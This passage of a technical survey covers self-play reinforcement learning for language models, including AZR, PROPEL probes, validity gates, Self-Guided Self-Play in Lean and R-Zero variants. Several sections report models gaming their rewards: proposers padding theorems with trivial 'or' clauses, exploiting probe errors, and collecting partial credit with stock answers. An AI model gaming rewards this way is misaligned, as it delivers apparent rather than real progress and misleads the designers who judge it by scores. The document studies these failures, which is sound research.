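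- **The determinism check.** The system runs the program twice on one input within the same Python session, so it can miss differences between sessions. For example, Python may order a set of words differently each time it starts. A program that turns such a set into a list could pass the check, and Python might then reject a reasonable answer.
- **Python as judge.** This gives AZR a grounded reward, meaning one that depends on something outside the model. The recorded answer to a deduction problem is what the program really returned.

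The seed had less influence on coding. When Zhao and colleagues seeded the collection with human-written problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point. Maths scores were lower than with the model's own problems.

Python also can't check the induction hint, which is written in ordinary English with no restrictions from AZR. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format and includes a faulty example. According to the hint, the function turns the number 0 into a list containing a zero, but the program returns an empty list. The model tested on it failed all eight attempts. AZR would give no reward for this task, but a hint that misled the learner only some of the time could still earn one.

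### The results in 2025

Zhao and colleagues averaged three coding tests and six maths tests, then took the mean of the two averages.

| Starting model | Before | After | Overall gain | Coding gain | Maths gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
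| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The three coding models improved mostly in maths, although they had practised only on Python problems. The 7B coding model's final score was 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. However, three models trained on human-curated maths data did better on the maths tests alone.

The larger models gained more, partly because the 14B model began with a lower maths average (20.2) than the 7B model (23.9). Model family also matters. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, describes a small student replication and cites findings that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are spurious. Some of the Qwen gains might therefore have happened without well-chosen problems. The Llama model improved much less and produced some worrying reasoning during training.

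Chae and colleagues tested whether AZR had learned to solve new kinds of problem or had become more reliable at ones it could already sometimes solve. They gave 3B and 7B models many attempts at each test problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. AZR solved more problems than the starting models with few attempts and slightly fewer with many, but the latter difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore mainly suggest that AZR had become more reliable.

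They also offer a proof that AZR cannot learn an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability. This limit is weak in practice because language models normally give at least a tiny probability to any sequence of words.

### What later systems changed

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also remove the pretrained model. They start with two networks with random weights. One writes programs that produce byte sequences, and the other learns to predict those sequences. With more computation, the second network got steadily better at predicting several kinds of natural data, although neither network had trained on any. The researchers call this a proof of concept. People still chose the learning method and the machine that runs the programs.

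Others have extended the approach to tasks beyond short Python functions. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes an optimisation problem in words, along with a formal version and code that calls a solver. It must then rebuild the formal version and the code from the words alone. As with AZR's hints, this works only if the words and the code describe the same problem. Explorer-Zero, which Liu and colleagues tested in simulated apps, can also prepare a model for later training on human-written tasks.

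R-Zero, the maths system that trains on majority answers, has no outside judge, but *R-Zero* (Huang, 2026) reports that a 4B model gained 6.49 points in maths and 7.54 in general reasoning. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) says that Agent0 also uses majority answers, but lets the model use tools and rewards the proposer for problems that lead to tool use.

Several later systems bring back human material. *Learning What to Practice* describes R-Few, which uses labelled examples, and SPICE, which takes questions and answers from documents. *CompassPlay* uses 32 reference maths problems. It also compares its method with SOAR, which trains a copy of the learner on each group of proposed problems and measures how much the copy improves. SOAR measures learning more directly but takes much more computation. In that comparison, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 hours of GPU time, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay*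 took 95.

### Predicting the solve rate with a probe

AZR calculates the proposer's reward from eight attempts at each new problem. This is manageable for short programs, but a single attempt to fix a bug in a real software project can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues therefore predict which tasks have a suitable solve rate.

Their method, PROPEL, uses activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes a text. A small classifier called a probe can learn to extract information from these numbers. PROPEL works as follows:

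1. The original proposer writes thousands of tasks. The target model, which the tasks are meant to challenge, attempts each one eight times. A task counts as useful if it succeeds one, two or three times.
2. A frozen copy of the original proposer reads the tasks, and the probe learns to predict from its activations which ones are useful.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the proposer. Invalid tasks earn −0.2, and valid ones earn the probe's score. The target model makes no attempts at this stage.
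4. After training, the researchers test the new tasks with real attempts.

Because the probe uses the frozen copy, the proposer can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It has to write different tasks.

In AZR's induction format, PROPEL raised the share of useful tasks from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3B target model and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7B one. For the 3B model, a single run that used real attempts during training reached 14.0%. That run needed 53,664 attempts, while labeling the probe's training tasks took 22,592.

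The probes were only modestly accurate. Their balanced accuracy, which gives useful and other tasks equal weight, was between 59% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. If 10 of 100 tasks are useful and a probe classifies 65% of each kind correctly, it would select 6.5 useful tasks and 31.5 others on average. Useful tasks would then make up 17% of the selection, up from 10% of the original set, but most of the selected tasks would still be unsuitable.

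### What the probe could miss

The probe's score estimates the solve rate, which is itself a proxy for how much a task teaches. A proposer trained on that score can learn to exploit errors in both.

The tasks became less varied as a result. For the 3B target model, the share of tasks on the most common topic, sorting, rose from 32% to 74%. When Wolf and colleagues used two probes and took the lower score, the share fell only to 69%. When they instead trained a second probe on the first one's mistakes, the share of the most common topic returned to 32% and 15.3% of tasks were useful, but this was a single run.

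The probe also pushed some tasks past the target difficulty. In the software experiment, the proposer inserted bugs into existing projects, and the target model tried up to three times to fix each one. A bug was useful if the model fixed it in some attempts but not all. On projects that the proposer had not trained on, the outcomes for valid bugs changed as follows.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
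|---|---|---|
| Fixed every time | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Fixed sometimes | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never fixed | 18.0% | 60.8% |

The share of useful bugs doubled, but the share never fixed by the model more than tripled. The probe seems to have been better at identifying easy bugs than at separating hard ones from those the model couldn't fix.

A task may not be worth practising even when the prediction is correct. One task from the trained proposer sorts a list, calculates running totals and returns the last total, which is just the sum of the list. The target model succeeded in two of eight attempts, so the task counted as useful, but it is unclear what a model would learn from it. Wolf and colleagues measured how often tasks reached the target solve rate, not how much a model improved by training on them.

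They also kept the target model fixed. In AZR, the learner changes with every update, so a probe trained on its early attempts would gradually become outdated, and designers would have to collect new attempts and retrain it.

A learner's written solution might also reveal problems that a probe's score does not, such as an answer copied from a global variable or a mistake caused by a misleading hint. Designers who use a probe could still run and read a small sample of real attempts throughout training.

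## What happens when invalid tasks are let into training

AZR runs every proposed program and discards those that crash or give inconsistent outputs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues tested whether a good reward could make bad tasks harmless without this filter. They switched the filter on and off under several rewards in a similar self-play loop, and concluded that it matters more than the reward. Their results support this for Python programs, but the evidence from other tasks is mixed.

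### The gate, the rewards and the two test beds

The researchers trained one language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and learner for up to 700 steps. The tasks resemble AZR's deduction problems, in which the learner predicts a program's output. The gate admits a task to the training pool only if it passes checks like AZR's. When the gate is off, every proposal the system can parse enters the pool.

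The learner's reward is either grounded or based on self-consistency. The grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. For the self-consistency reward, the learner answers each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 that agree with it.

The proposer earns 1 minus the learner's solve rate over eight attempts. The grounded version marks these attempts against Python's output, while the ungrounded version marks them against the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the task. The ungrounded proposer can therefore earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output for an easy program, because the learner's correct answers then count as failures.

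Python's quirks could cause trouble by themselves, and the model had already learned a lot of Python in pretraining. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y)) means "x − y if x is greater than y, otherwise x × y", so it gives 15 when x is 3 and y is 5. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, a whole number. The gate for this language admits an expression only if it gives a result for all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2. This excludes dividing by y, for instance, because y can be 0.

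### Results of the seven runs

The table gives accuracy on test problems after training. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the artificial-language test.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Learner's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
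| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. The Python-trained models showed the same split on two other skills, working out a program's input and writing code.

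The most surprising result came from the gated runs with a self-consistency reward. The learner's accuracy came within four points of the fully grounded run, even though its reward never depended on a true answer. These runs still had some outside information, because the gate used Python to check that each program had a definite output.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Suppose a program prints 12, and the learner's 16 answers split as follows.

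| Answer | Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 0.44 | +0.13 |
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Four different answers | 1 each | 0.06 | −0.24 |

Training mainly makes 14 more likely, because that answer scores furthest above the group's average. If 12 attempts later give 14 and the other four give 12, the wrong answer scores 0.125 above the average and the correct one 0.375 below it, so training makes the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 attempts give 14, every reward equals the average, and this task provides no signal that could undo the mistake.

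Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the learner's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy. In the two ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the learner's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions with majority voting. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each question agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

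A group can settle on a wrong answer even when the task is valid, so this mechanism alone does not explain why the gate helps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on majority-vote training on maths problems with several models, including Qwen3-4B-Base. Each update combines the effects of many problems, so if the majority is wrong in a different way on each one, the errors mostly cancel out. When the researchers flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they flipped the same share using one rule for every problem, which favoured certain lengths of answer, the direction was not preserved.

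Invalid programs may produce this kind of shared error. A program that crashes has no correct output to predict, so the easiest way for the learner to give consistent answers on many such programs is to use the same stock answer for all of them. Pu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the collapse they saw.

### Programs with more than one possible output

The ungated Python runs with a grounded learner also failed, and self-consistency cannot explain why. According to Pu and colleagues, the pools in these runs filled with programs whose output depended on things the learner could not predict, such as the order in which Python stores a set, the way it displays decimals, or side effects.

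For example, a program might join three words from a set into one string. If all six possible orders were equally likely, no learner could be right more than a sixth of the time. The proposer would then earn about 0.83 for the task, because its published reward formula has no exception for tasks that are hard only because they are unpredictable.

This explains why the learner stopped improving, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, because a purely random reward should leave a model roughly where it started. Training on the ungated pool probably taught the learner a harmful habit, such as giving a stock response to programs that crash, but the paper does not identify one.

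### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In Python, with the gate off and a self-consistency learner, the run with a grounded proposer, whose reward uses true answers, collapsed in fewer steps than the run with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since grounding might be expected to make collapse less likely.

They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs. The learner's answers to these programs converge more easily, so its self-consistency reward rises faster. The proposer's access to the truth does not help the learner, because the learner's reward still depends only on agreement among its answers. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67, so the problem arises only without the gate.

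The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from comparing only two runs. The explanation also conflicts with the paper's other argument that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer even finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18. It is therefore safer to conclude that grounding the proposer does not protect an ungrounded learner than to conclude that it generally speeds up collapse.

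### How much leakage training can tolerate

Real gates are rarely perfect, so the researchers also tested leaky gates, which let each failed program through with probability ε. They tried seven values of ε from 0 to 1, with an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency learner.

Problems appeared in the training data before they appeared in test accuracy. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but dropped to 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

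A designer who monitored only a broader average over several tests would have noticed this collapse much too late. At ε = 0.40, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, because it included easier problems and other kinds of task. It fell below its starting value only at ε = 0.70.

A check that lets through 5% of invalid tasks is more dangerous when the proposer writes mostly bad programs. If 90 of 100 proposals are invalid, the check admits 4.5 of them on average, alongside the 10 valid ones, so invalid tasks make up 31% of the new material.

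Pu and colleagues compare their result with the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, which covers noisy grading on a fixed set of tasks. In that theory, training still improves the model as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. By analogy, training should still work with a gate that admits every valid task and 40% of invalid ones. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback, because invalid tasks also change what the proposer writes next. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the theory concerns errors in grading answers, while the gate makes errors in admitting tasks. These learners also had no grader with access to true answers.

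Loosening the gate also did not fix the shortage of new tasks late in training. With a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool at that stage, and leaks of up to 20% did not make more proposals eligible. In the fully grounded run, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly by replaying old tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

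Another run started the leak late, with a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. At step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. Oddly, this was also far below the 0.668 from the run that leaked 5% from the beginning. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance differences between runs may be large. Such differences matter little for the drop from 0.67 to nearly zero, but they make the exact thresholds unreliable.

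### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

The results in the artificial language limit how far the claim extends. Without the gate, both runs with a grounded learner stayed near the starting accuracy of 0.53, while both runs with a self-consistency learner fell below it. In that setting, the reward determined whether training collapsed. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself serves the same purpose as the gate, because none of its expressions can have an ambiguous output. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the need for a separate gate depends on the environment.

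The artificial-language test is also too small to measure the gate's benefit precisely. With 150 questions, each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the test can't distinguish one ungated run's score of 0.58 from the scores of 0.60 to 0.63 with the gate.

*Search Self-play* (2025) includes a similar test with a 7B model. The proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question that leads to it, and the learner has to search for the answer. The gate gives the learner the documents the proposer found and rejects the question if the learner still can't answer it. The table shows average scores on two groups of tests.

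| Training | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| With the gate | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Without the gate | 49.5 | 36.7 |

Without the gate, nearly all the benefit disappeared, but the model did not collapse. The test kept some simple filters, such as one that rejected questions containing their own answer, so it was milder than removing every check.

The proposer could also get invalid questions through this check. After finding five biographies, it might generate the question "Who was born earliest?", which is easy to answer from those documents but meaningless in an open search. The researchers made this harder by mixing unrelated documents into the check. Adding four gave the best results, while adding seven gave worse results than adding none.

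Two other papers partly support the emphasis on data. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the proposer inserts bugs into software. Rewarding it only for bugs that passed consistency checks worked almost as well as adding a reward for suitable difficulty. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes stalled self-play to a lack of learnable information in the generated data, not to poor optimisation of the reward.

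### Collapse on valid problems

The strongest evidence that the gate is not enough comes from training on human-written maths problems, which don't need a gate to exclude crashing or ambiguous programs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model with majority voting on about 17,000 such problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

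*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Pu and colleagues used. Majority-vote training first raised the model's score on a maths test from 61.5% to 79.2%, but the score had fallen to 47.5% by the end of training. The tasks were valid, so valid tasks do not always prevent a self-consistency reward from harming performance.

The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted at most 700 steps, which may have been too short to show collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Even with the most stable settings found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. The gated learners in *Survive or Collapse*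 spent much of their training replaying old tasks, so a limited supply of new ones may have helped keep them stable.

According to He and colleagues, the outcome depends on the answers the model tends to give before training. They prove that if the most common answer to a problem never changes during training, the model converges on that answer, right or wrong. Pu and colleagues used the same starting model throughout, so they could not measure how much the choice of model matters. A gate might be less effective for a weaker model whose most common answers are usually wrong, even on valid programs.

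Many proposed remedies change the reward or how the system computes it. Shafayat and colleagues used fixed majority answers from the original model, which stabilised training and gave about the same accuracy as the best of the unstable runs. Bai and colleagues took a quarter of the votes from a slowly changing copy of the model and discarded unusually confident answers, and their model finished at 79.75% instead of 47.5%. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), voting stayed accurate when the system compared answers across rephrased versions of a question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to votes that a tool has checked, so the reward again depends partly on evidence from outside the model.

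Some reward fixes would not help when invalid tasks are not filtered out of the pool. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, increase the penalty for wrong answers that training has made more likely. This requires knowing which answers are wrong, and the recorded output of an ambiguous program may be misleading.

A grounded reward on well-defined tasks can also fail if it is too generous. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model practised predicting how simulated objects move and earned partial credit for answers close to the true values. On one type of task, its average reward was 0.373, although it got no answers exactly right in 100 rounds. On others, it learned to collect partial credit by answering that objects had started at rest. A stricter gate would not have removed that incentive, because the fault was in the scoring.

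## Self-Guided Self-Play: how proposed theorems degrade in long runs

The compiler for Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a learner can't earn reward for one that is nearly right. Bailey, Wen and colleagues used Lean to run self-play for much longer than earlier work had in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). They found that a proposer can still drift towards statements that are true and hard to prove but teach the learner little.

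### True statements that are not worth proving

A formal statement has premises and a conclusion. The proposer writes the statement, the learner writes a proof, and the compiler checks that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the statement is useful. For example, it would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 3 and less than 2 is prime, because no number meets both conditions.

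As an invented example, suppose the designer wants the learner to prove that, for positive a, b and c,

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

A good practice statement would be that x/y + y/x ≥ 2 for all positive x and y. Applying it to each pair of the three sums b + c, c + a and a + b leads to the target.

A degenerate practice statement might read, "If x, y and z are positive and z < 100, then x³ + 1 < y, or x + y = 7z, or x/y > y + 3, or x² + 4 ≥ 4x." The last part is always true, because x² − 4x + 4 equals (x − 2)², which is never negative, so the whole statement is true. The learner only has to find that part among the distractions to prove the statement, which does little to help it with the target.

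When Bailey and colleagues based the proposer's reward only on the solve rate, over 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This happened even though the prompt still gave the proposer an unsolved target and asked for a simpler statement that would help prove it. Adding clauses is probably an easy way to make a statement harder without a new mathematical idea.

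### How the Guide changes the reward

The researchers' remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third model, the Guide, to score the proposer's statements. All three models started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was already trained to write Lean proofs. The targets were 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, that software had translated into Lean. The researchers had removed problems that were easy or seemed impossible to prove.

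One round goes as follows:

1. For each target that the learner has not yet proved, the proposer writes one related but simpler statement.
2. The learner attempts every target and every new statement eight times, and the compiler checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new statement for its relevance to the target and its clarity.
4. The learner trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems it solved more than half the time. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the Guide's score.

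The researchers first trained the Guide on 2,048 examples of correctly formatted scores, because the original model used the right format only 55% of the time. They then kept it frozen during self-play.

The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 minus the solve rate. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch. The Guide's score is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

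Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has an unnecessary premise and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, as it is for conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, the whole score is zero.

Suppose the learner proves the good statement above in three of eight attempts and the degenerate statement in one of eight, and neither solve rate is in the top 30%. With plausible Guide scores, the rewards would be as follows.

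| | Good statement | Degenerate statement |
|---|---|---|
| R_solve | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Relevance | 4 | 2 |
| Complexity | 0 | 4 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 |
| R_guide | 7 | 0 |
| Combined reward | 4.375 | 0 |

The degenerate statement ranks higher on solve rate alone, but the Guide reverses the ranking. The system then rescales the rewards within each batch, so only their relative size matters.

The formula can still reward an irrelevant statement more than a useful one. A clear statement unrelated to the target can score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 from the Guide, and it earns 3.5 if the learner proves it in one of eight attempts. A directly useful statement with a Guide score of 7 earns only 2.625 if the learner proves it in five of eight attempts.

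### Results and ablations

Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of targets that the learner had proved at least once. To estimate where this share would level off, they fitted the curve

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the number of outputs the models have generated, R_0 is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve. The ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which the researchers describe as 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. This is an extrapolation, but refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the ceiling by only about 1.1%.

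The self-play run also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone never solved. It generated about twice as many outputs as the comparison run, so some of these additional proofs may come from the extra computation.

After 200 rounds, the 7B learner had proved more targets than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved with four attempts at each (its "pass@4"). By then the learner had attempted each target about 1,600 times and trained on its successes. The comparison therefore shows how much self-play can improve a small model's results on a fixed set of problems, not that the small model is generally better at proving theorems.

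The ablations suggest that the targets mattered more than the Guide. Without the Guide, the estimated ceiling fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop little larger than the uncertainty in the fit. The full system was still ahead throughout training. When the researchers removed both the Guide and the targets from the proposer's side, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone. The proposer still wrote many statements of suitable difficulty, but practising them didn't help with the targets.

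The collapse into "or" statements did only modest damage in this experiment. But it became pronounced after about four million outputs, and the damage might grow in a longer run.

Freezing the proposer is a simpler way to prevent drift. The version with a frozen proposer did better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than the version with a trained proposer and no Guide. The learner soon mastered the kinds of statement the frozen proposer could write, which left it with less and less to practise.

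The learner's training algorithm can also stop the proposer from improving. When the researchers used CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem, the learner's attempts became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer had no reward to learn from, and self-play did essentially nothing to raise the learner's ceiling.

### The people behind the Guide's taste

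The Guide scores statements automatically, but people set its standards. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the statements it produced, and repeatedly changed the Guide's prompt so that statements with the flaws they found would score lower. They report that the details of this prompt greatly affect the statements produced.

The final rubric explicitly penalises "or" clauses, so their low share in the main run shows that the Guide can enforce a rule against a known flaw. It is weaker evidence that the Guide would detect a new one. Unlike OMNI-EPIC's frozen task generator, the proposer is trained to increase the scores the Guide gives it, so designers would still need to read samples during training to catch flaws that the rubric omits.

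Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone changes as the learner improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour statements that soon lead to a proof of their target. There is some evidence that such statements exist, since the learner trained on more of the statements written for a target in the period before it proved that target. But this could also happen if the learner were simply getting better at that area of mathematics.

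### A theory of conjecturers

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask when a proposer, or "conjecturer", can keep a learner improving. They treat all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every model of a given type proves them at similar rates. In the simplest version, the proposer starts from a known theorem and moves to a random neighbour. The new theorem becomes training material for the next round if the learner proves it.

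Suppose the learner proves a known theorem with probability at least p. Chen and Li assume that the success rates of neighbours differ by at most p/2, so the learner proves any neighbour with probability at least p/2. If p is 0.5, the chance of proving a given neighbour at least once in 16 attempts is at least 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%.

The network must also offer enough ways out of what the learner already knows. For any finite set of theorems, add up the number of links at each one. At least a fixed fraction of that total, 1/κ, must lead outside the set. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the learner can prove after t rounds then grows at least in proportion to

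[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

Here ε is the share of the training distribution on which the learner's success rate stays below p, and must be less than 1/(2κ²). For example, if κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed growth is about 18% per round.

This exponential growth could still consist of worthless theorems. Adding an "or" clause to a true conclusion always gives another true conclusion, so there are endlessly many degenerate statements. Chen and Li acknowledge the problem, citing ever more complex arithmetic as an example, so they propose measuring the diversity of a learner's knowledge by how many theorems lie within a few steps of one it can prove.

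The improved proposer favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. In a hypothetical network, closely related theorems form clusters of 101, and each theorem links to all the others in its cluster and to four elsewhere. A random proposer would leave its cluster on about 4% of steps, and the improved one on about 80%.

This makes exploration faster, but it gives the proposer no information about which clusters people care about. A large cluster of unfamiliar but pointless statements would count as much as an equally large branch of useful mathematics. Bailey and colleagues' targets provide that information.

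### R-Zero: when a majority vote replaces the proof checker

Many questions have no equivalent of the Lean compiler. R-Zero relies on majority answers instead, so both the answers and the questions can deteriorate.

In each round, R-Zero first trains the proposer against a frozen learner. The learner answers each question ten times, and the proposer earns

1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| − (repetition penalty)

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The penalty is the share of the batch that has similar wording. The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the learner trains on those where three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.

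Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the learner answers 24 five times, 12 three times and something else twice. Then p̂ is 0.5, so the proposer gets the highest possible reward before the repetition penalty. The question passes the filter, and the learner trains to answer 24. R-Zero's measure of difficulty is the same whether the learner is right half the time or makes the same mistake half the time.

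Such mistakes are likely to become more common as the questions get harder. *AERO* (2026) measured this in its own self-play runs with a different 7B model. By the fifth and last round, only 35.06% of majority answers matched those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 can also be wrong, but a learner trained on the majority answers would often have been training on errors. AERO's own labelling method was more accurate, though its accuracy also fell over the rounds.

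Huang reports that models trained with R-Zero improved at first but eventually got worse at every size tested, with larger models declining later. The smallest, with 0.6B parameters, peaked after the first round, while the 4B model improved for three rounds.

DiagEvo, the system in *Learning What to Practice*, excludes doubtful labels by rejecting a question unless its most common answer is clearly ahead of the second most common. If the leading answer needed twice as many votes as the runner-up, the five-to-three vote above would fail. A question would still pass if a clear majority agreed on a wrong answer.

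DiagEvo also has a separate language model compare answers that disagree with the majority to ones that agree. It records the apparent cause of each error, and the proposer writes new questions that target those causes. On five maths tests, an 8B model trained this way averaged 72.3%, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. But when the majority is wrong, the diagnosis is wrong too. If the majority answered 24 in the example, DiagEvo would treat the reasoning behind the correct answer, 12, as the error to fix.

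### R-Diverse: different words, same skill

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for R-Zero's decline. Its questions can look varied while requiring the same few skills. For instance, one question is to find the smallest n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 5 and n + 2 by 7, and another is the same problem with 5, 7 and 11. The wording penalty can also miss questions repeated from earlier rounds, because it compares only questions in the current batch.

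The researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's training. The absolute figures are probably high, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to count questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Some increase is likely because the pool of earlier questions keeps growing. With R-Diverse, however, the share fell from 59% to 53%.

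R-Diverse compares the methods of solution instead of the words. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function, replacing names such as "apples" with plain variables. Another model converts the function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions have similar lists. The proposer then loses reward for resembling questions from any earlier round:

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

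If the closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The largest reward for difficulty is 0.5, so the penalty would cancel half of it. R-Diverse applies the same skill-based comparison within each batch and mixes earlier questions into the learner's training.

With R-Diverse, the 4B model's average score on seven maths tests rose in all five rounds, from 42.6 to 52.6. With R-Zero, it peaked at 49.1 and fell to 42.9 by round five, close to its starting score. R-Diverse finished at 49.6 without the penalty and replay based on earlier rounds, and at 50.5 without the skill-based comparison.

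R-Diverse still uses majority answers as labels, so these results suggest that loss of variety caused much of R-Zero's decline. They don't rule out wrong labels as a cause, since majority answers may also have been more accurate on R-Diverse's questions.

A varied set of problems can still include invalid ones. One published example is to find the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such n exists, because a square has an odd number of divisors. The Python translation would not reveal this kind of flaw, because the coding model is prompted to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and not to complain.

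### Human examples and documents as anchors

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds a little human data to R-Zero. R-Few uses 1% or 5% (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

The proposer's prompt includes between zero and five of the human examples, chosen at random. The learner also trains on human examples and generated questions of intermediate difficulty, with extra weight on the human examples.

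SPICE instead gives documents to the proposer, which writes a question whose answer appears in the text. The correct answer therefore comes from the document rather than from a vote. The proposer's reward is highest when the learner's answers vary by an amount that indicates the question is suitably difficult.

The table shows average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a comparison model trained on all of WebInstruct.

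| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

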